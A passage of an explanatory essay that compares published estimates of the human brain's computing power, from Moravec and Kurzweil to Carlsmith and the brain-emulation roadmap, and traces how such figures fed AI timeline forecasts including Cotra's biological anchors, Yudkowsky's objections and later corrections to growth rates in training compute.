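| Drexler, 2019 | Match | Comparison with AI tasks | 10^12 to 10^13 | Brain fraction |
| Drexler's method with Mistral Large 4, 2026 | Match | Comparison with conversation | 4 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^13 | Brain fraction and hidden reasoning |
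| Moravec, 1998 | Match | Scaling from the retina | 10^14 | How much the retina computes |
| Christiano, 2020 | Match | Data traffic compared with a V100's | Up to 10^14 | Computing is proportional to communication |
| Merkle, 1989 | Match | Energy of nerve impulses | 2 × 10^15 | Distance between synapses |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Match | Count of neural signalling | 10^13 to 10^17 | Detail needed in each neuron |
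| Kurzweil, 1999 | Match | Count of connections | 2 × 10^16 | 200 events per connection per second |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | Match | Count of neural signalling | At least 6 × 10^16 | 50 FLOP per spike arrival |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Match | Traversed edges per second | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Brains have the same ratio as supercomputers |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Match | Scaling from neural networks of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | The retina needs as much computing as the networks |
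| Thagard, 2002 | Match | Count of proteins | 10^21 or 10^23 | Every protein is a processor |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | Match | Count of microtubule states | 10^21 or 10^28 | Microtubules compute |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, level 3 | Copy | Groups of neurons | 10^15 | Average activity is enough |
| Level 4 | Copy | Spiking neurons | 10^18 (inputs give 10^19) | Every synapse updates 1,000 times a second |
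| Kurzweil, 2005 | Copy | Count of connections | 10^19 | 1,000 calculations per event |
| *State of Brain Emulation Report*, 2025 | Copy | Neuron equations | About 10^20 | Synapses update without spikes |
| Mouse cortex run, 2025 | Copy | Scaling to a human brain | 2 × 10^21 | A human neuron costs as much as a mouse's |
| Level 5 | Copy | Electrophysiology | 10^22 (inputs give 10^21) | Compartments per neuron |
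| Level 6 | Copy | Metabolites | 10^25 | Every chemical updates 10,000 times a second |
| Levels 7 to 10 | Copy | Proteins to single molecules | 10^26 to 10^43 | No coarser level is enough |
| Christiano, 2020 | Upper bound | Energy from ATP | 2 × 10^19 | Ten ATP molecules per FLOP |
| Landauer's principle | Upper bound | Heat from erasing bits | 7 × 10^21 | One FLOP per bit erased |

Agreement among the signalling counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of them share a method and would all be wrong if that method were wrong. Carlsmith lists these nine, which multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, and finds that they differ mainly in their inputs. Their results range from about 10^12 to 10^17. Bostrom got 10^17 in 1998 by assuming that neurons fire 100 times a second, while the physicist Max Tegmark got 10^15 in 2017 by assuming one spike a second.

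### Proteins and microtubules

Thagard argued that the brain's processors include its proteins as well as its neurons. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17, but the product is 10^20. Carlsmith reports Thagard's final estimate as 10^21 calculations per second, but Sandberg and Bostrom report it as 10^23.

The top of the published range depends on which summary of Tuszynski's estimate one reads. Tuszynski counted several possible states for each building block of microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Sandberg and Bostrom say his estimate assumes that these states can switch in nanoseconds. They give it as 10^28 operations a second, although the 8 × 10^19 bits of storage they list would make 8 × 10^28 at one switch per nanosecond. Carlsmith gives Tuszynski's figure as 10^21.

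Few people rely on either estimate, because counting molecules that change state doesn't show that the changes affect what a brain can do. Liver cells are also full of proteins and microtubules, so by the same method a liver would have enormous computing power. Carlsmith holds that a process inside a neuron matters to performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. Energy is also a problem, because 10^28 operations a second would use at least 30 megawatts if each erased one bit, and the brain uses only 20 watts.

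Without these two entries, the highest figure in the roadmap's appendix is about 10^18, so they account for ten of the sixteen orders of magnitude in the published range.

### From 10^15 to 10^25

Carlsmith's count has three parts. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, and he thinks a similar amount would cover learning. To compute when neurons fire, he allows 10^13 FLOP/s across the brain if a very simple unit is enough, and 10^17 FLOP/s if every neuron needs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. His median for a brain model of this type is about 10^15 FLOP/s.

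The simplest way to reach 10^15 is to take 10^15 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, and allow one FLOP per spike. A few changes turn this into the roadmap's figures:

| Change to the calculation | Factor | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: one FLOP per spike arrival | | 10^15 |
| Update every synapse each millisecond, with or without a spike | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Allow 10 FLOP per update | 10 | 10^19 |
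| Replace the synapses with as many compartments, and shorten the time step to 0.1 milliseconds | 10 | 10^20 |
| Allow 100 FLOP per step for voltages and ion channels | 10 | 10^21 |
| Allow 1,000 FLOP per step, as the printed level 5 figure does | 10 | 10^22 |
| Track 100 chemicals in each of ten times as many compartments | 1,000 | 10^25 |

The first thousandfold increase accounts for the whole gap between 10^15 and the printed level 4 figure. It need not reflect any disagreement about the brain, since a program may be able to skip the idle milliseconds. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built a simulator that updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s, so the saving may be hard to achieve on real machines.

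The saving also disappears if something important happens between spikes. Suppose each neuron's dendrites contain 100 subunits that combine their inputs nonlinearly, and each subunit needs 10 FLOP every millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, that is 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10^18 with 1,000 subunits per neuron. A learning rule that adjusted every synapse each millisecond would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for each FLOP it used per synapse per update. The choice of when to update is therefore partly an engineering decision, but it also depends on the open question of what neurons do between spikes.

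The later steps mostly add biological detail. One factor of ten, between 10^21 and 10^22, comes from the confusion of units at level 5, and another comes from the unexplained rise in the number of compartments at level 6. The rest of the increase comes from including ion channels and chemistry.

### Between Drexler and Carlsmith

Drexler's three tasks imply 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s for a whole brain, 100 to 1,000 times less than Carlsmith's median. Drexler and Carlsmith were both estimating what it takes to match the brain's performance, so the difference between copying the brain and matching its performance can't explain this gap.

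The gap would close if each task used a smaller fraction of the brain than Drexler assumed. By the corrected figures, machines need around 10^10 FLOP/s for each of the three tasks: labelling images, transcribing speech and translating text. A whole-brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would require each task to occupy about 10^-5 of the brain, or 15 cubic millimetres. Drexler assumed 10^-3 for images and speech and 10^-2 for translation. A fraction of 10^-4 would give 10^14 FLOP/s, the upper limit of his stated conclusion.

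The gap could also close if the higher estimate came down. With 10^14 synapses, one spike per synapse every ten seconds and one FLOP per spike, synapses need only 10^13 FLOP/s, and very simple firing decisions need about the same. Learning, which Drexler leaves out, might explain another factor of two of the gap.

Carlsmith's and Drexler's estimates may not conflict. Carlsmith looks for an amount of computing power that is enough, and if 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, then 10^15 is too. His estimate of 10^15 is for a model that reproduces the signalling of individual neurons, while Drexler's 10^13 is for software that can work in any way. Both could be right if such software is about a hundred times more efficient than a model of neurons.

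### Differences of question and differences of fact

A copy of a brain would need more computing than a machine that only did the same tasks, so estimates for the two would still differ even if neuroscientists worked out exactly what every part of a neuron does.

Drexler partly blurs the distinction when he converts levels 3, 4 and 5 of the roadmap into capacity ratios of 1, 10^-3 and 10^-7 and compares them with his own ratios of 10 to 1,000. His arithmetic is correct for the roadmap's printed figures, although the roadmap's inputs give 10^-4 and 10^-6 for levels 4 and 5. But his ratio R compares how much useful work a machine and a brain can do, and the computation needed to emulate something is a poor measure of the work it does. A V100 chip, for example, would be rated about 200,000 times as powerful as its maker claims if it were judged by the computation needed to simulate its transistors.

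The comparison fairly supports his limited point that matching neural activity to digital operations gives very different answers from comparing tasks. He also says plainly that the levels are for emulation. It would be unfair to read 10^-7 as the roadmap's estimate of how a 1 PFLOP/s machine compares with a person. His ratio of 0.1 for Kurzweil's estimate is a better comparison, because Kurzweil's 10^16 was for performing the brain's functions.

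People disagree about how much detail a neuron model needs, which is a question of fact. The best evidence in Carlsmith's review for a high figure is a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for that one cell, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. When the researchers removed the currents through one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

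That result is a reason to take dendrites seriously, but it doesn't establish that a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. Their network also had to predict the timing of single spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than the brain's tasks require. Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, argued that dendrites should add little computation because their tree-like branching limits the number of places where signals can combine. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear step takes 1,010 FLOP, and giving it ten dendritic subunits raises this to only 1,120. The argument is weaker if the subunits need updating every millisecond and the synapses don't. Carlsmith puts the chance that matching a brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10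 percent.

With so little evidence, estimates depend heavily on people's starting assumptions. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted start with simple models that have had some success and want proof that more detail is needed, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof that a model can leave anything out. Neither side can currently provide the proof the other wants. Many of the experts also said that people's views on this subject can come from gut feeling, training, or wanting their own research to matter.

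The brain fraction is also partly a matter of fact, but with better brain scans, someone would still have to decide how much of a region's work counts as the same task.

### Whether a brain has a FLOP/s figure

Carlsmith doubts that any single number deserves the name "the brain's FLOP/s". In his bridge analogy, nobody can say how many bricks are equivalent to the steel without first saying what the bricks are supposed to achieve. He finds four things that people might mean by the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s, and each has problems:

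- The least computing that could do the brain's tasks by any method, which is hard to work out from a single example. This is probably what Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though neither is entirely clear about it.
- The computing needed to do the tasks in a brain-like way. Somebody then has to choose how brain-like, and no choice is obviously right. The roadmap's figures run from 10^15 to 10^43 depending on that choice.
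- The computing needed by software that engineers could realistically find. The answer depends on training methods as well as on the brain.
- Some other analogy with engineered computers, such as a counterpart to a chip's rated speed. Carlsmith argues that such analogies either reduce to one of the first two meanings or raise new questions of their own.

A more radical objection is that FLOP/s is the wrong measure for brains. Brains have no central clock, do a vast number of things at once, use noisy analog signals, and depend on a body. Unlike most computers, they also don't keep memory separate from processing. Carlsmith replies that his estimates require only that a computer performing enough FLOPs could do the same tasks as a brain, even if the brain itself performs nothing resembling a FLOP.

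On that view, a difference between brains and computers matters only if it changes how much arithmetic the computer needs. The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that noise leaves a neuron's voltage with only about 6 to 7 bits of resolution, so a computer wouldn't need unlimited precision to imitate analog signals. Randomness at synapses may also take little computation to imitate, since a program can draw random numbers, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might control this randomness in complicated ways. The objection about memory is the strongest, and Carlsmith's figures don't address it because he assumes the computer has enough memory and bandwidth.

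Carlsmith's reply doesn't address the objection that computers couldn't do everything a brain does. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued versions of this objection, which Carlsmith assumes is wrong without trying to refute it. If they were right about even one of the brain's tasks, no number of FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain, though estimates for recognising images or translating sentences would still hold.

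## From brain estimates to dates for human-level AI

The simplest way to turn a brain estimate into a date is to work out when people will be able to afford a computer that fast, and assume that human-level AI will follow soon afterwards. Moravec and Kurzweil both made forecasts this way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more elaborate and influential forecast that included the computation needed for training. Many forecasters now think her median date of about 2050 was too late, though not mainly because of the brain estimate.

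### Waiting for the hardware

Moravec (2004) recounts his own predictions of human-level AI in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the computers that AI researchers then used. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec wrote up his estimate in 1974. The price of transistors had been falling a hundredfold every decade, and he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years. In his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still predicted human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

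No such project began, so Moravec postponed the date. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he replaced the count of switching operations with the retina calculation, scaled it up to the whole brain by number of neurons, and got 10^13. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14, the figure in his published paper.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, says that Moravec's 1988 forecast put human-level AI in 2010. He says this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary argument with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, so the words he gives them are his own. Moravec's history gives 2020 or 2030 for the same brain estimate. The dates differ because 2010 is for a supercomputer and the later date is for a $10,000 computer.

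Kurzweil's dates, as Yudkowsky paraphrases them, came from a higher brain estimate and a faster trend. A $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power in 2023 and have ten billion times as much by 2049. These dates imply a tenfold improvement every 2.6 years, which is faster than either of the trends Sandberg and Bostrom later used.

| Forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Date |
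|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | A supercomputer | About 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | A $1,000 computer | 2023 |

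Both men had reasons to think software would follow the hardware. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods from increasingly detailed scans, and he predicted that a machine would be able to pass as human in conversation by 2029. Moravec argued that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers' computers do. Those computers had stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades. When they reached 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s, robots began to do things they couldn't do before, such as driving long distances at speed.

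In the commentary on his paper from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he argues that the extra power is needed for unconscious thought, which makes up most of human intelligence. He says robots would have to acquire it in stages, roughly as animals did. In his view, McCarthy and others made a giant mistake in trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer. If so, a laboratory could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else.

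*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also combined brain estimates with hardware trends to make a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. By 2004 several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Yudkowsky's dialogue dates this to 2008, which is too late. At the price of an H100, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2023. That is a third of Moravec's 1998 figure, and on either of the roadmap's trends $1,000 would buy the full figure by about 2026. The machine Kurzweil predicted was 600 times faster than its price would buy. It would arrive about 7 years late at the pace he predicted, and 18 years late on the commodity trend.

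In 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner had about 170 times the speed Moravec had given for a brain in *Mind Children*, but nobody had software that could make it do what a person does. His forecast of human-level AI on cheap machines could still come true, although the programs that have come closest learned mainly from text and did not progress through the abilities of animals first.

Both forecasts leave out the computing needed for training. A computer exactly as fast as a brain would take 32 years to do as much computing as a brain does in its first 32 years, and it would have learned as much by then only if it learned equally well.

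### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She split the question into how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when a developer could pay for it. When she released the draft, she warned that many of its inputs were still changing.

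For the first part she started from Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and looked for biological processes that might count as training. She called the resulting estimates anchors. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra raised this figure. A summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives about 10^27 FLOP for the anchor and 10^28 as her final median. One reason for going higher is that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another is that a low figure would have made it quite likely that a training run about as large as the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, could already produce transformative AI.

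The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, counts all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with as much computing power as a nematode worm, and got about 10^41 FLOP. If neurons appeared 600 million years (2 × 10^16 seconds) ago, that is about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal. A worm like *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so each would account for about 17 FLOP/s.

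The evolution figure rests on rough guesses about animals that may have had little to do with how humans became intelligent. It also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms and tries a different estimate based on thermodynamics. On the other hand, a developer using gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, should need far less computation than random mutation and selection did.

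Three anchors between the two extremes use the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computing, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for someone reading text. Based on the proportions of existing networks, a model of this size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

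The amount of data it needs depends on what she called the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that guesses the next word finds out at once. A model learning to run a company might have to wait months. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a midpoint of about 32 on a logarithmic scale. Working backwards from her median gives about one data point for each parameter:

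10^16 FLOP × 32 seconds × 3 × 10^14 data points = 10^32 FLOP

Each of the two longer ranges multiplies the horizon by 1,000. Her medians rise by somewhat less than that.

The genome anchor keeps the same computing speed but allows only as many parameters as there are bytes in human DNA, about 750 million. It requires a long horizon, because in evolution, feedback on a genome comes only after an animal has lived and either reproduced or failed to.

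| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15 to 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome's number of parameters | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 15 to 20% |
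| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are too low | | 10% |

(The short and long horizons together get 35 percent, but summaries disagree about which of them gets 20 and which gets 15.)

For the second part, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's richest country. The model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) restates that median and gives a chance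 of roughly 15 percent by 2036. That same year, she changed her own median to 2040.

### Passing the lifetime anchor

GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth of the bare lifetime figure. Google's PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is plausible for the hardware of the time, since a cluster like Colossus would do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at a third of its peak speed.

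So the largest run had used 500 times the computation in the bare lifetime anchor. It had also passed the anchor for every brain estimate in Carlsmith's range, because the highest estimate, 10^17 FLOP/s, comes to 10^26 FLOP over 10^9 seconds. None of the models trained at this scale could do everything an adult can. If Carlsmith's range is right, a lifetime's worth of brain computation was not enough with the training methods developers had.

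The models may learn less from each FLOP than a brain does, a child may get better data, or evolution may have done much of the training before birth. Any of these would explain the result without changing the brain estimate, so the result is not good evidence that the brain uses more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

Cotra measured the compute requirement in terms of 2020 methods, so whether models have passed her own median of 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor depends on how much algorithms have improved since then. She expected efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would be equivalent to 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020, still short of the anchor. If efficiency has instead grown threefold a year, as a later estimate suggests, the run would be equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 12 times the anchor. Nothing like a second Industrial Revolution had followed,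 so Cotra's low weight on the lifetime anchor looks justified. The short-horizon anchor would still be about 800 times larger than the run's 2020 equivalent.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that newer measurements have narrowed the estimate of the horizon too. The research group METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2026 that length was several hours and approaching a day. Alexander infers that a horizon of seconds isn't enough. He also doubts that AI needs a horizon of years, since people can usually split large projects into shorter jobs.

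This treats two different quantities as one. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before it can learn from a mistake, while METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can finish. Models trained mostly to predict the next word, with feedback at every step, can now do work that takes a person hours. Short-horizon training might therefore carry over to long tasks, and the lower network anchor could then be enough.

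### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to predict the date of human-level AI this way, whichever anchor one chooses. In his view the date depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to graph, but nobody can graph the other two, and biology supplies only one data point, the amount of computing that evolution's design happened to need. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, so AI could arrive using much more computing than a brain or much less.

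His best-known argument for this is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is worthless. They also use computation differently, and he thinks the brain's FLOP/s seem more relevant only because people know less about how either one uses computation.

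He also argues, more narrowly, that an estimate of the computing power today's methods would need is predictably too high for a date thirty years away, because researchers look for the most efficient method. He gave mixture of experts as an example of a technique that might change the requirements, although he didn't expect it to lead anywhere. The technique did succeed, and Mistral Large 4 uses it.

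Cotra's model does include falling requirements, as the Open Philanthropy character in the dialogue points out. Yudkowsky replies that if requirements halve every two to three years, methods from 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times the computation. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers, and he found the idea absurd. If requirements instead fell threefold a year, the factor over those fifteen years would be about 14 million. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt Cotra's rate, but a weaker reason to reject using any rate, unless no amount of computation would have been enough with the older methods.

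Another defence is that the framework assumes less than its critics think. A reader who commented on Cotra's draft compared it to a climate model, which people can run with their own inputs. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can enter a much higher requirement and a different rate of improvement. Epoch AI also describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when AI will arrive by any route. Yudkowsky could accept this and still object to treating 2050 as the median. Cotra partly agreed, since she thought her model gave too little probability to transformative AI arriving by late dates, when researchers would have had time to find other routes.

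The energy analogy is overstated, because the performance of language models has improved fairly predictably with the computation used to train them, while nobody has found a comparable relationship with the 20 watts that a brain uses. Computation is therefore a sensible quantity to forecast, but this doesn't show that a machine becomes as capable as a person when it matches the brain's computation. The training runs that passed the lifetime anchor suggest that matching the brain isn't enough, at least for training.

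Some of Cotra's conclusions hardly depend on the anchors. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out on his blog Cold Takes that models comparable in size to the brain were likely within about a decade. If the trends continued, computing power would go within a century from too scarce to run such a model to plentiful, even by cautious estimates. Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to doubt either claim.

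### Why 2050 was too late

The clearest accounting is a report card that John Crox published in 2025, which Astral Codex Ten summarises. Crox graded a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up AI research. Davidson's median date was 2043, compared with Cotra's 2053. Crox compared both models' inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The most important input is growth in effective compute, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

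| Yearly growth | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected growth in efficiency. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. The two models were close on spending and chip prices but left out developers' tendency to train for longer.

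Alexander estimates that GPT-3 is about twelve orders of magnitude short of human-level AI. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 2032. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's full model, the model's predicted date moved to 2030.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. This adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error in this input. The rest came from the study's rate. AlexNet's level of performance was an easy target by then, and later research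 found much faster progress on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had criticised her for basing so much on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that she should have assumed faster algorithmic progress. He also thought she was too confident, because her model treated the rates of improvement as fixed numbers. Letting them vary would have given more probability to early dates. With the rates fixed, she gave a probability of less than 10 percent to AI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026.

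The brain comparison has also been criticized. Cotra guessed that current technology was about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays David Schneider-Joseph's point that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning in 2020. They would have produced much the same estimate twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms improved enormously in that time.

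Alexander thinks the forecast failed because of one bad input and that the method deserves credit. He notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed Cotra's date, because the high and low anchors cancel out. This is less reassuring than he suggests, since an average can be reasonable just because an unreasonably high number offsets an unreasonably low one.

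A less generous reading is that Cotra would have arrived at about 2050 even with a different estimate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky suspected something similar in 2021. He cited the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, and joked that he now knew which adjustable number had produced the thirty. Nobody can test this suspicion, but Cotra published her model, so Crox could correct the inputs without guessing how they fitted together.

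Opinions also differ on whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a new approach to make the calculation obsolete. Astral Codex Ten says none has, and that the only notable break since 2020 was the arrival in 2024 of models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. Others think this is the kind of change he meant, because it lets developers improve performance without a larger training run. Whichever side is right, his conclusion that 2050 was too late has held up better than Cotra's median.

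### What an order of magnitude is worth in years

A disagreement about the brain's computing power shifts a forecast only by the time it takes available computing power to grow by the same factor. In the part of Yudkowsky's dialogue set in 1988, Moravec says that an error of three orders of magnitude would move his date by only ten years. Sandberg and Bostrom used slower growth trends, but the computing power used in training runs has grown much faster than any of these trends.

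| Trend | Years for a tenfold increase | Two orders of magnitude | Four orders | Ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, commodity computers | 6.4 | 13 | 26 | 64 |
| Roadmap, supercomputers | 3.7 | 7 | 15 | 37 |
| Training compute at 3.6-fold a year | 1.8 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Training compute at fivefold a year | 1.4 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Effective compute at 10.7-fold a year | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Two of Drexler's three cases imply 10^13 FLOP/s, which differs from Carlsmith's median by two orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, and his median differs from the roadmap's figure for level 6 by ten.

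The rows measure different things. The roadmap's trends are for computing per dollar, so they apply to someone who wants to run an emulation on a fixed budget. The faster rates for training compute include rapid growth in spending. The last row also counts better algorithms, which would help an AI developer but wouldn't necessarily make it cheaper to emulate a particular brain.

The main reason to doubt that ten orders of magnitude will take only 14 years is that this pace depends on growth in spending, which has a limit. On the commodity trend, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, so fivefold annual growth requires developers to increase spending or training time by another factor of 3.5. If the largest run costs $500 million and spending alone makes up the difference, the cost would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of GDP, about $300 billion for the United States,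 in roughly five years. Computation would have grown by about 3.6 orders of magnitude by then. With spending fixed at that level, the remaining 6.4 orders of magnitude would take another 41 years, for a total of 46.

Electricity would become a problem at about the same time. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 170,000 H100s at a third of their peak speed, and at 700 watts each they draw about 120 megawatts. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would raise that to around 380 gigawatts, most of the average electricity output of the United States. Newer chips will need less power per operation, but their efficiency would have to improve very quickly to offset this growth. Developers also can't keep lengthening training runs for long, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms can still finish first.

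### How forecasters work now

Many current forecasts start from what AI systems can do and don't use a brain estimate. One method extends METR's trend in time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. By May 2026 METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI could begin serious self-improvement once its horizon reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.

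A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Models would reach a one-month horizon in a little over a year if the horizon doubles every four months, or in about two years if it doubles every seven. This assumes that the tasks are typical of real work. According to Astral Codex Ten, the horizon needed in practice might correspond to a very different number on METR's graph.

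Other forecasters model how much AI will speed up its own development. This matters because the rates in the table above come from research that people mostly did themselves. In Davidson's model, including this effect made the median date ten years earlier. Forecasters have to estimate, with little past data, how much of the work AI can take over at each stage and how soon the remaining human work, or a shortage of computing for experiments, will become the bottleneck.

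In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when they expected human-level AI. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also put the full automation of all occupations at 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Such a large difference between the answers to two similar questions is a good reason not to rely on either date.

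In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the dates under discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later ones mostly from people who expect the current approach to fail. Brain estimates have little influence on that range. Some forecasters still use Cotra's framework but judge the required training computation from how current models perform.

With effective compute growing tenfold a year, replacing Carlsmith's median with Drexler's lower figure shifts a forecast by about two years. Disagreement over how quickly AI will speed up research has a much larger effect. If spending levels off and algorithms improve more slowly, replacing the median could shift the forecast by 7 to 13 years.
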